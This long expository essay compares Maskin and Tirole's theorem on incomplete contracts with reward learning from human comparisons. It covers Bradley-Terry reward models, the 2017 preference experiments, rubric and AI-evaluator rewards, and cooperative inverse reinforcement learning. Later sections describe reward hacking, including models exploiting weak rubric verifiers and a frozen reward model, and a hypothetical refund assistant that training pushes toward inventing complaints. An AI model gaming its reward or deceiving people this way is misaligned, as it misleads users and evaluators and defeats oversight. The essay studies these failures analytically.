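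Fines also lose their force if the parties can renegotiate. A buyer who expects the seller to split his fine with her, instead of paying it to an outsider, may make even a justified challenge fail. In Tirole's research example, a client who has promised 6 for an innovation worth 10 can reject it as useless and then bargain the price down to 5. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answered the critics with a model in which, as Maskin describes it, a mechanism leaves the parties no better off than having no contract. Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could bind themselves, for instance with a clause letting either one collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract. They also show that risk aversion can solve the problem. In Maskin's version, a failed challenge leads to a coin toss, in which the seller either pays the buyer a large sum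 g or receives g from her. A risk-neutral buyer gains nothing from this on average, so she has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. If g is large enough, a risk-averse seller will fear the toss as much as any fixed fine. Under somewhat stronger conditions than before, neither renegotiation nor indescribability then leaves the parties worse off, though Maskin and Tirole accept that indescribability is more likely to matter when parties can renegotiate.

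### Welfare neutrality

Ash and sulfur led to the same payoffs, so the plant and the mine lost nothing by having a contract that couldn't distinguish them. Welfare neutrality makes this a general requirement. Maskin and Tirole call two states θ and θ′ equivalent if, after a relabeling r of the physical actions,

uᵢ(x, yᵢ | θ) = αᵢ uᵢ(r(x), yᵢ | θ′) + βᵢ, with αᵢ > 0,

for each party i, every action x and every payment yᵢ. The factor αᵢ and the constant βᵢ change the numbers but not how the party would choose, even between gambles. A contract f is welfare-neutral if the payoffs it gives in equivalent states are related in the same way:

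uᵢ(f(θ) | θ) = αᵢ uᵢ(f(θ′) | θ′) + βᵢ.

Every procedure at date 2 requires this, because the parties face the same choices under different names in equivalent states. Whatever they would do in one state, they could therefore also do in the other.

Maskin and Tirole give an example in which this causes a loss. At date 1, party 2 either works or shirks. Two actions are then available, and they are physically different if he worked than if he shirked. Each cell lists party 1's payoff and then party 2's, with 1 already subtracted from party 2's if he worked.

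| | Action both like less | Action both like more |
|---|---|---|
| Party 2 worked | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Party 2 shirked | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

If the parties can describe the actions at signing, they can agree on the better action if Party 2 works and the worse one if he shirks. He then gets 4 by working and 2 by shirking, so he works. The court can enforce this agreement without measuring anyone's payoff, because the actions available show whether he worked.

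Without descriptions, the contract has to choose between the actions by their payoffs. Working adds 3 to party 1's payoff and takes 1 from party 2's, whichever action follows, so the two rows are equivalent. If the contract gives the worse action a probability of λ after work, it must do the same after shirking. Party 2 can expect

λ + 4(1 − λ) = 4 − 3λ if he works, and

2λ + 5(1 − λ) = 5 − 3λ if he shirks.

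Shirking is better for him by 1 for every λ, so he always shirks. The parties get 2 and 5 at best, whereas a contract that described the actions would have given them 5 and 4.

In another of their examples, party 2 makes a widget for party 1. Working raises the chance of high quality but doesn't guarantee it. It also turns the widget blue, whereas shirking turns it red, and nobody cares about the color. Parties who foresee the colors can agree on payment for a blue widget and none for a red one. Party 2 then works and bears no risk, which he values because he is risk-averse. If they can't foresee the colors, his pay has to depend on quality, so he bears the risk of working and still producing a low-quality widget. Suppose working lowers his utility by 1 and raises the chance of high quality from 50% to 75%. His pay must then give him at least 4 more in utility for high quality than for low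 quality, because working raises his chance of getting the difference by only 25 percentage points. Even if he works, he has a 25% chance of not getting it.

### Signals that people must describe beforehand

Maskin and Tirole conclude from such cases that parties cannot elicit a signal afterward if it no longer affects anyone's preferences, so they have to describe it beforehand. The challenge procedure worked because a buyer's value for the good affected her choices. A buyer with a red widget makes the same choices as a buyer with a blue one of equal quality, so no offer can reveal the color.

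This applies to many ordinary measures of performance. In the standard economic model of employment, pay depends on the employer's profit because profit carries information about effort. Once earned, that profit may have no effect on what either side wants next. Tirole gives the example of an employee's past services, which both sides may remember but be unable to prove through any such procedure. He acknowledges that courts and company headquarters do reward past service, perhaps because they want a reputation for fairness. In that case the information still matters to the arbitrator's future.

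People may be unable to describe a signal beforehand even if they would recognize it at once. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, cite US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who doubted that he could define hard-core pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. In their model, exactly one of two people will receive an income of 1, and the two want to share that risk. They know the probabilities, and a court can verify everything afterward, but a contract can mention only a finite number of features of the situation. Al-Najjar and colleagues construct cases in which no finite list of features changes the odds of who receives the income, so even the best such contract provides no insurance. They prove that this result requires an unusual kind of probability. They add that only a procedure for revealing information afterward could help the parties. By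 Tirole's reasoning, such a procedure could work only if receiving the income changed how the parties would choose later.

### When welfare neutrality costs nothing

Theorem 2 in Maskin and Tirole's paper shows that every complete contract has a welfare-neutral counterpart with the same expected payoffs at every level of investment, if two conditions hold. First, the parties' investments must not change the relative odds of equivalent states. Second, the ratio between the two parties' marginal utilities of money, meaning what an extra unit is worth to each, must be the same in equivalent states.

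The coal example illustrates the proof. Ash had a probability of 0.4 and sulfur 0.3, and both led to pattern A, in which the cleaner coal was worth 10 to the plant. Suppose that under a complete contract the plant pays 6 for the cleaner coal if the problem is ash and 8 if it is sulfur. The plant then gains 4 in one state and 2 in the other, so the contract isn't welfare-neutral. The parties can replace these prices with a lottery, held in both states, that sets the price at 6 with probability 4/7 and at 8 with probability 3/7. At signing, each company expects the same payoff as before, and the contract no longer distinguishes ash from sulfur.

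The lottery works because its odds match those of the two states at every level of investment. No single lottery could do this if better washing equipment made ash less likely relative to sulfur. Removing a price that depended on the impurity could then weaken the mine's incentive to buy the equipment. The work-or-shirk and widget examples violate this condition completely, since effort alone decides which row or color appears.

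Maskin and Tirole illustrate the condition on money with an insurance example. One of two people will lose a sum and the other will gain the same sum, and each is equally likely to be the loser. One action cancels both changes, and another doubles them. Their wealth does not affect how they rank gambles. At signing, both want to cancel. Once they know who has lost, the loser still wants to cancel but the winner wants to double. If they cannot describe the actions beforehand, their contract can only set how often each party gets its preferred action. Whichever party gets its preference will cancel after losing and double after winning, so they cannot insure each other fully.

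### How much rationality to assume

According to Maskin and Tirole, virtually every model of incomplete contracts they knew of satisfied the conditions of Theorem 2. These models left contracts incomplete because foreseeing and describing contingencies was too hard or too costly, yet they also assumed that the parties could calculate the payoffs from any investment. Tirole calls this a tension between rationality and transaction costs, the costs of foreseeing, writing and enforcing terms. Parties rational enough to calculate payoffs should also be able to design a contract that makes up for the missing descriptions.

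Maskin and Tirole do not conclude that real people can do this. They say that a justifiable reaction to their theorems would be to call for "a weaker form of rationality", and that economists have made little progress in modeling one. Three years later, Maskin granted that one could accuse him of relying "exceedingly heavily" on people's ability to foresee their payoffs. He thought limits on this ability might explain why contracts are incomplete, but he knew of no useful model that described those limits realistically.

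Tirole writes that the theorem may be "more a challenge to modeling than a descriptive phenomenon". He believes better descriptions could still be useful even where its conditions hold. He expects arrangements such as ownership, authority and patents to be popular partly because they work tolerably well when the parties have misjudged the future. People can also learn how these arrangements work in one setting and apply the lesson in another, which they could not do with a mechanism built around a particular list of payoffs.

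## How reward learning turns judgments of outcomes into a reward function

The parties to a number-based contract must assign numbers to their payoffs before anything has happened. In reward learning, an evaluator, who may be a person or an AI standing in for one, only has to pick the better of two results that already exist. A program then turns thousands of these choices into a reward function.

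### The training loop

Suppose the owner of the box-moving robot trains it this way. The robot first makes some attempts, more or less at random. A program shows her recordings of two attempts, and she picks the one she prefers. After many choices, the program fits a reward model, a neural network that predicts her choices by giving every recording a score. The network computes the score from the recording, so it can also score attempts she never saw. The robot then practices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to make high-scoring behavior more common. The new policy leads to new kinds of attempts, so she compares some of those, and the program updates the reward model.

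Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time. Their evaluators watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped any pair that an evaluator marked "can't tell". It trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed evaluators the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this way of choosing pairs worked worse than choosing them at random.

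The method needs a reward model because reinforcement learning requires far more scores than people could give. The evaluators in these experiments judged less than 1% of what the systems did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the simulated robot practiced for about 70 hours to learn a backflip, while the evaluator worked for less than one hour.

With a language model, an attempt is an answer to a prompt, and evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed. The company first taught the model to answer questions, using about 10,000 mostly human-written examples. It then collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit a reward model, and trained the language model against the scores on 31,000 prompts. The usual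 objective for this last step is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × D(π, π₀),

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and D measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π₀. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, which limits how much the training can exploit errors in the scores.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B as

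P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outcomes. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and it rises as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose that evaluators compare three finished jobs. They prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Solving the formula for the score gaps gives

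r_A − r_B = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 and r_B − r_C = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

If C has a score of 0, then B has 2 and A has 3. The gap between A and C is 3, so evaluators should prefer A to C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%, even though nobody has compared the two.

With thousands of outcomes, the program can't solve for each gap separately. Instead it adjusts the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice:

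loss = −ln P(winner over loser) = ln(1 + exp(r_loser − r_winner)).

The loss is close to zero if the winner scores far above the loser, and large if the winner scores far below. The table gives the average loss for A and B when evaluators prefer A 73% of the time.

| Score gap between A and B | Loss when A wins | Loss when B wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
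| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.67 |

A gap of 2 gives a lower loss than a gap of 1 when A wins, but its higher loss in the 27% of comparisons that B wins more than offsets this. The average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, where the predicted probability that A wins equals the observed 73%.

The 95% for A over C is a prediction based on assumptions that people may violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of them. The model doesn't allow for ties. It assumes that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, and that an outcome's score doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available. It also reduces all of an outcome's qualities to one number. Suppose that evaluators like A for its speed and C for its neatness, and choose A over C only 80% of the time. That rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 between their scores, but the gaps from the other two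 comparisons add up to 3. No three scores fit all of these choices, so the program computes compromise scores that get each of them somewhat wrong.

Because people also make mistakes on easy questions, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random. Half of those answers will favor the worse clip, so the predicted probability that the evaluator picks the better one cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap between their rewards.

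### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to every score in the example gives A, B and C scores of 103, 102 and 100, but leaves the gaps at 1 and 2. The formula uses only the gaps, so every predicted probability and every loss stays the same, and more comparisons could not distinguish the two sets of scores.

The comparisons therefore can't show whether any of the three jobs was good. A may be excellent, or all three may have wrecked the room and A wrecked it least. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in language models the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately, because evaluators only compare answers to the same prompt. This does no harm if the model only has to choose among answers to a prompt, since the same answer still scores highest. It would matter to a designer who wanted the system to turn down any job it could only do badly, because no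 score marks the point where doing a job becomes worse than not doing it.

Adding a constant to the reward can also change behavior when jobs vary in length. Suppose the reward model gives the robot a score for each second, and every score is too high by 1. Evaluators can't detect the error by comparing clips of equal length, but a robot that maximizes its total score has a reason to work slowly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that evaluators could in theory fix the zero point by comparing stretches of behavior of different lengths, including an empty stretch, which scores zero by definition.

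In the example, the evaluators revealed that B's lead over C was twice A's lead over B, but only because they sometimes disagreed with themselves. An evaluator who always picked the better job would reveal only the order of the three. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can therefore determine a reward function more fully than perfect ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but real evaluators seldom fit such a formula. If the evaluators in the example had been tired and had preferred A to B only 60% of the time, the estimated gap between A and B would have been 0.4 instead of 1, although the jobs were the same.

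Large losses are the hardest to measure in this way. Suppose the robot's owner gains 1 from each box and loses 50 if the vase breaks. She will prefer nine boxes and an intact vase to ten boxes and a broken vase, but she would also prefer this if the loss were only 10. The difference matters when the robot must decide whether to take a risk. Suppose a shortcut lets it move ten boxes instead of nine, with a 5% chance of breaking the vase. If the loss is 10, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 on average, which is more than the 9 from going around, so the robot should take it. If the loss is 50, the shortcut is worth only 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and the robot should go around.

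The owner could settle this by comparing gambles instead of finished jobs. If she prefers nine boxes for certain to the shortcut, the vase is worth more than 20 to her. Skalse and colleagues show that a full set of choices between gambles determines the total score of every course of events that can happen in the training environment, apart from the zero point and the unit of measurement. If the room has no vase, the choices don't determine the score for breaking one, and the reward model's score depends on how the network happens to generalize.

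### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, but hid that function from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary training with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The system made substantial progress on most of them, but in Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same training method did with the real score. The game gives points for passing cars, which a beginner rarely manages by chance, whereas the evaluators rewarded any progress toward passing one. The evaluators worked for 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the task.

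The researchers then turned to behavior for which no reward function existed. They used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to run on one leg, 900 to teach one to do a backflip, and about 1,300 to teach a driver in Enduro to keep level with other cars. According to OpenAI's post, the team also wrote a reward for the backflip by hand in two hours, though they had expressed doubt in the paper that this could be done. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that depended mainly on its height. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. The backflip could therefore be described, though with difficulty, and using comparisons saved about an hour of work and gave a better result.

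DeepMind (2017), whose researchers worked on the project with OpenAI, wrote that the method removes the need for a person to specify a goal in advance. That description fits the backflip, where the researchers gave the feedback themselves and knew what they wanted. It fits the other tests less well, because most of the evaluators there were contractors with written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen". The instructions also defined what was better in each task. For the hopping robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. In the submarine game Seaquest, it was good to shoot fish and pick up divers, and very bad to run out of air.

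Somebody had therefore already worked out which results mattered. The descriptions could be short because people understood them and could apply them to scenes the instructions didn't mention. Nobody had to define "upright" in terms of joint angles, as a programmer would. On the task with the four-legged "ant" robot, the instruction to prefer an upright robot helped the human evaluators outperform simulated ones that used the task's original reward, which included a cruder bonus for staying upright.

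The evaluators could also only teach preferences about things they could see in the video clips. The original robotics tasks penalized large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque isn't visible in a video.

The researchers also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. A simulated evaluator made the comparisons using the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and few being won. The judgments were correct but covered only part of what mattered. The researchers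 concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

### Two assumptions about people and tasks

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the same approach for much broader tasks, up to running a business. The system would learn from people's feedback what to achieve, and use reinforcement learning to work out how. The evaluator then wouldn't need to know which of the system's actions led to a good result.

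Their proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a program can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They point out that people can usually work out what others want, and that machine learning has already captured other concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes an animal in a photograph look like a cat. They add that some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning would be the only way to convey them.

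Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function exists whenever some course of behavior would be acceptable, because one could reward every acceptable course and no others. They recognize that a network still might not be able to learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data. By the same argument, a complete contract also exists in principle for any situation.

Their second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an extremely long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. The assumption fails for a question with a yes-or-no answer, because someone who can't answer it can't judge the answer either. They argue it holds if the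 user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. For outcomes too complex for people to judge alone, they propose using AI systems trained on simpler tasks to help.

The second assumption can hold without the first. The robot's owner can tell at a glance that a broken vase is bad, so the second holds for her. But if no vase appears in the recordings, she can't judge one, and the first assumption then depends on how the reward model generalizes from other things. Leike and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which is that a system must learn to avoid some outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone nearby, without ever causing them. Evaluators therefore can't wait to see the injury and mark it down. Someone has to think of it beforehand, and perhaps stage or simulate it, which is much like describing a contingency.

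### AI evaluators, rubrics and automatic checks

Learning a reward model from comparisons is still the standard approach to fitting language models to human preferences, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). But developers now combine it with several other sources of reward, some of which require them to describe much more in advance.

Letting an AI do the comparing is the change that adds the least description. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. A developer can ask the AI which of two answers is better without listing anything. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, the AI also receives a principle from a written list, such as that the answer should be truthful. These principles are general enough to apply to prompts nobody has thought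 of. Some AI evaluators write a critique before they give a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that on some reasoning tasks these evaluators typically do better than models that output only a number.

Developers who use AI evaluators avoid describing situations by relying on what the AI has already learned about good and bad answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased. For instance, AI models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. With more comparisons, random errors average out, but the reward model learns a consistent bias more precisely.

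Written rubrics bring back much more description. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each, and developers normally have an AI write a separate one for every training prompt. Lambert's example is a prompt for five obscure artifacts to include in a museum exhibition. Its rubric has ten items, including that there must be exactly five artifacts and that each must come from a different culture and period. A template for science questions specifies 7 to 20 items per question, including "pitfalls", or common mistakes that lower the score. The robot's designer would have to list pitfalls in the same way to penalize the vase, the electrical sockets and the walls one by one.

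A broadly worded rubric item can cover things its author never imagined. "Nothing in the room is damaged" would protect a vase, for example, but it would not stop the robot from blocking a fire exit with boxes. *Open Rubric System* (2026) moves further toward general wording by giving an AI evaluator one "meta-rubric" to guide its reasoning.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions. An AI verifier decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and a panel of three other AI judges then assessed the results. When the verifier was weak, the models made large gains in score that the panel did not confirm. For example, the verifier might give full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Stronger verifiers made far fewer such errors, but they still favored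 answers that judges without a rubric rated as worse overall. The models' answers improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that require something to be present, while becoming less accurate, concise and relevant. Wang and Huang's model predicts this pattern when evaluators score only some dimensions of quality.

Automatic checks replace evaluators with a program that compares a final answer in mathematics with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests. A mathematics problem needs very little description, because one correct number covers every way of reaching it. But the approach works only if there is a correct answer to check, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, and somebody must have that answer for each training problem. A simple check also accepts faulty reasoning that reaches the right number, whereas *From Holistic Evaluation to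 Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning steps.

Tests for code are closer to a contingent contract. Each one specifies a situation, in the form of an input, and what the program should do in it. A developer who writes 50 tests has described 50 situations, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

Developers often combine these methods. In Lambert's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly with automatic checks on reasoning problems, then added a final stage that combined such checks with reward models based on preferences. He thinks preference training is most useful for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. For those qualities, developers still rely on someone recognizing the better answer.

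## Matching reward learning to the theorem part by part

A buyer who inspects a delivered good before deciding whether to pay is judging an outcome, and doesn't have to describe the good beforehand. An evaluator who picks the better of two finished answers does something similar.

Wang and colleagues match reward learning to the standard economic model of contracts. The provider of the reward model is the principal, who offers the contract. The language model is the agent, its answer is the outcome, and the reward model is the contract, because it assigns a number to whichever answer the language model gives. A cap on rewards corresponds to a cap on payments. But in the standard model, the principal already knows the possible outcomes and what each is worth to her. Maskin and Tirole's theorem has more parts, because the people making the contract cannot describe the possible actions and must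 later prove what each is worth. The match in this table is an inference from the two literatures.

| Part | Irrelevance theorem | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the payoffs | Both parties, once the state arrives | The evaluator, for the outcomes she sees |
| When people reveal them | After the state arrives | During training, mostly before the system meets the situations it is for |
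| What people fix in advance | The payoffs to aim for and the rules of the procedure | The training method, the form of the reward model and the evaluators' instructions |
| What links payoffs to actions | The deciphering key, which a party announces at date 2 | The reward model, which scores results, and the policy, which produces them |
| Who checks honesty | The other party, who knows the truth and gains by exposing a lie | Usually nobody |
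| What punishes a false report | A fine | Usually nothing |

### The case for the analogy

Maskin and Tirole justify leaving states out of a contract by saying that "it is only payoffs that ultimately matter". If so, people who can recognize a payoff should not need to describe what led to it. The buyer in their simplest contract doesn't need to know how the seller made the good, or why this good turned out to be the relevant one.

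Leike and colleagues put their evaluator in the same position, because the training algorithm works out which actions led to a good result, a task called credit assignment. A user who taught by demonstration would instead have to know roughly what to do in each situation, in effect writing a contingent contract by example.

The theorem's more complicated procedures also resemble reward learning. Maskin's seller tests a buyer by letting her choose between two deals, and a reward model learns from choices between two results. The deals include money, which makes the choices more informative. A buyer who accepts a unit at 8 and refuses it at 11 shows that she values it between 8 and 11, compared with not trading. Comparisons between finished jobs don't show what a job is worth compared with no job, but the robot's owner could show this by choosing between a job at a given price and no job.

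Reward learning also seems to require less of people. The plant and the mine had to list their possible payoffs and agree on probabilities in advance, whereas an evaluator only judges the results she sees. But she sees only a small sample, so the reward model has to predict her judgments of the rest.

### Where the numbers come from

A number-based contract starts with payoffs and adds the actions later. The plant and the mine agreed on option 2 under pattern A, and found out ten years later that option 2 was low-ash coal. In reward learning, evaluators start with actual results, and a program then works out the numbers.

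This changes what the deciphering key has to do. In the theorem, the value of a physical action x to party i is

πᵢ(σ⁻¹(x), yᵢ).

The parties use the key σ to find the action's number, then look up the payoff for that number, whereas a reward model maps x to a score in one step. Maskin and Tirole allow a different key in every state, and a party announces the key when both parties can see the actions and dispute the announcement. A single reward model has to serve as the key for every state, including states that no evaluator has seen.

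The theorem also bans any rule that depends on a physical property of an action, apart from the fallback. Christiano and colleagues told their evaluators to pick the clip in which better things happen, which would satisfy this ban, but they also told them to reward shooting fish in Seaquest, which would violate it. Reward learning in practice therefore mixes judgments of value with descriptions written in advance, so its successes don't show how well the judgments would work alone.

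### Judging before the state arrives

Suppose the power plant used reward learning to buy its coal. For ten years its manager rates deliveries, and a program fits the formula

score = c − s × (percent sulfur) − h × (percent ash).

Sulfur varies between 1% and 3% over these years, but ash is always 8%. The ratings show that s is 2, but they can't determine h, because a formula with c = 10 and h = 0 gives every past delivery the same score as one with c = 18 and h = 1. Then the mine opens a new seam and can supply coal with either 4% or 15% ash, both with 1% sulfur. The first formula gives both kinds a score of 8, while the second gives the cleaner coal 12 and the dirtier coal 1. Under a number-based contract, the plant would make its claims about the two kinds of coal after seeing them.

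Leike and colleagues note that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those in their training data. They consider this problem worse for the reward model than for the policy. When the policy fails in a new setting, further training can sometimes fix it if the reward model still works.

The gap can appear even if the world stays the same. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model on an Atari game, froze it, and then trained a new player from scratch on its scores. The reward model's scores kept rising while the player's real performance plummeted. The new player had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, which human feedback could no longer correct because the model was frozen.

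A designer could try to collect judgments of new outcomes before they occur. Leike and colleagues suggest generating videos of hypothetical events for people to rate, but warn that the videos might leave out important details or make no sense to viewers. They think feedback in words may be more feasible. But a manager who writes "avoid coal with a lot of ash" has described the contingency, which is what the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. The designer could instead keep collecting judgments while the system is in use, which is closer to the theorem's timing.

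Leike and colleagues also suggest that a system that has learned to do many real tasks may already have concepts close to the ones people care about, and would then need much less feedback. A reward model built on a language model has probably learned from text that ash is bad for boilers, so it might prefer the cleaner coal without any ratings that involved ash. The plant's manager would not have to describe the contingency because other people already had. This would not help with a kind of damage that nobody has written about.

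### A judge without a challenger

The mine had a reason to expose a false claim by the plant and knew enough to do so. In reward learning, an evaluator's answer usually goes straight into the data, even if it is biased.

She may also have a reason to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues cite Buening and colleagues (2025), who showed that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing training methods. Suppose a program averages three people's ratings of an answer. One person thinks the answer deserves a 6, and the other two think it deserves a 2. If everyone is honest, the average is 3.3. If the first person reports 10, the average rises to 4.7, which is closer to what she wants. Under Maskin's procedure, another party could test her report by offering her the answer at a price of 8. Someone who valued it at 10 would buy it, but she would not. The test only works on a person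 who pays for the result and receives it, and a contractor who rates answers for a wage doesn't pay for them or receive them.

Reward learning's lack of challenges may matter less than it seems, because Aghion and colleagues showed that challenges can fail when the parties have even slightly different information. Challenges also catch lies but not shared mistakes. If the plant and the mine both wrongly believed that low-ash coal was better, neither would dispute the claim. Evaluators who are honest but mistaken need a challenger who knows more than they do, and some researchers want AI systems that debate each other to fill that role.

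*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a more basic reply, which is that an AI designer doesn't need a challenger because she faces no opponent. Agents in economic models are people with their own desires. In AI, according to the paper, misalignment comes entirely from a gap in information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in.

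The paper models the relationship as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot learns about it by watching her. She gains nothing by misleading it, since she would bear the cost of its mistakes. The last two rows of the table then have no purpose. Fines, courts and payments to outsiders were all there to deal with opposed interests.

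Sharing a reward can even give the human a reason to teach. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better by giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Her best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, so even a fully cooperative person may choose differently when a robot is learning from her.

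The reply is convincing for that robot, because its reward is the human's reward. Most reward learning trains a system to maximize the scores of a reward model, and those scores can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its stated reward differs from what people value, because the system and the people then each pursue their own measure of success, even at the other's expense. They reserve "strongly strategic" for possible future systems that might rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people. An error in the scores is enough to create a conflict of interest with a weakly strategic system, even if the system has no desires of its own.

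This leaves the designer in a worse position than the plant. The mine and the plant had opposing interests, but self-interest also led each company to expose the other's false claims. A system trained on a reward model gains from an evaluator's mistake whenever the mistake raises its score, and training gives it no reason to point the mistake out. The designer therefore faces the conflict of interest that made the theorem's procedures necessary, but lacks the challenges those procedures rely on.

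### Honest and forbidden routes to the same result

A welfare-neutral contract can't pay more for a blue widget than for an equally good red one, even if the color shows whether someone worked. Rewards based only on results have a similar limit, because two results that look equally good to the evaluator get the same score no matter how the system reached them.

Suppose an AI assistant writes to companies to get refunds for its user. It can state the facts, which works 60% of the time, or invent a complaint, which works 90% of the time. The user sees only whether the money arrives. If a refund scores 10 and a refusal scores 0, honest letters score 6 on average and dishonest ones 9, so training favors dishonesty.

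Suppose the user also reads the letters and takes off p points when she notices an invented complaint. If she notices every one, any penalty above 3 makes honesty the better policy. If she notices one in ten, the average score for dishonesty is 9 − 0.1p, so p has to exceed 30, three times the score for the refund.

The evaluator also has to care about the lie. A user who reads the letter and is happy to have the money will give it the highest rating, so somebody else has to object. Unlike the parties in the theorem, an evaluator who is paid to judge can report a widget's color, or an invented complaint, just because her instructions ask for it. Reward learning can therefore go beyond welfare neutrality, but only if somebody puts the forbidden method into the instructions. This agrees with Maskin and Tirole's conclusion that people must describe such signals beforehand. Reports like these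 also depend on the evaluator's honesty, since she has nothing at stake.

Evaluators see more under some methods than others. The video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments showed what the simulated robots were doing as well as where they ended up, so a viewer could have marked down a robot for pushing through an obstacle. Leike and colleagues likewise attach rewards to whole histories of behavior when they argue that a suitable reward function exists. Under their proposal for using AI assistants to help judge complex outcomes, people may also give feedback on the reasoning behind a result, though this is optional and may be difficult if they can't interpret the system.

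Leike and colleagues also suggest dividing a system in two. One part would write a readable plan, and the other would carry it out once the user approved it. The user could then stop an invented complaint before the letter went out, but only if the plan mentioned it.

Judging the process more closely loses some of the advantages of judging outcomes. In some training methods, people reward each action as it happens. Leike and colleagues point out that this puts credit assignment back on the user, leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm, and limits the system's ingenuity. Go players, for example, would have marked down AlphaGo's move 37, which turned the game in its favor. A person who judges every step has to know what a good step is in each situation, which is close to what a complete contract would require of her.

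### Whether a prior can replace foresight

The plant and the mine knew that pattern A had a probability of 0.7. Evaluators never give probabilities for future payoffs, but some reward learning methods contain something that looks similar. These methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions a person might have, and revise it as evidence comes in.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning matches the theorem in one important way, because the human and the robot both know the prior, just as Maskin and Tirole's parties share a forecast. But the plant already knows what it wants, and the forecast is about which pattern will occur. In the 2016 game, the prior over θ is about what the human wants, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and it contains little information about the future.

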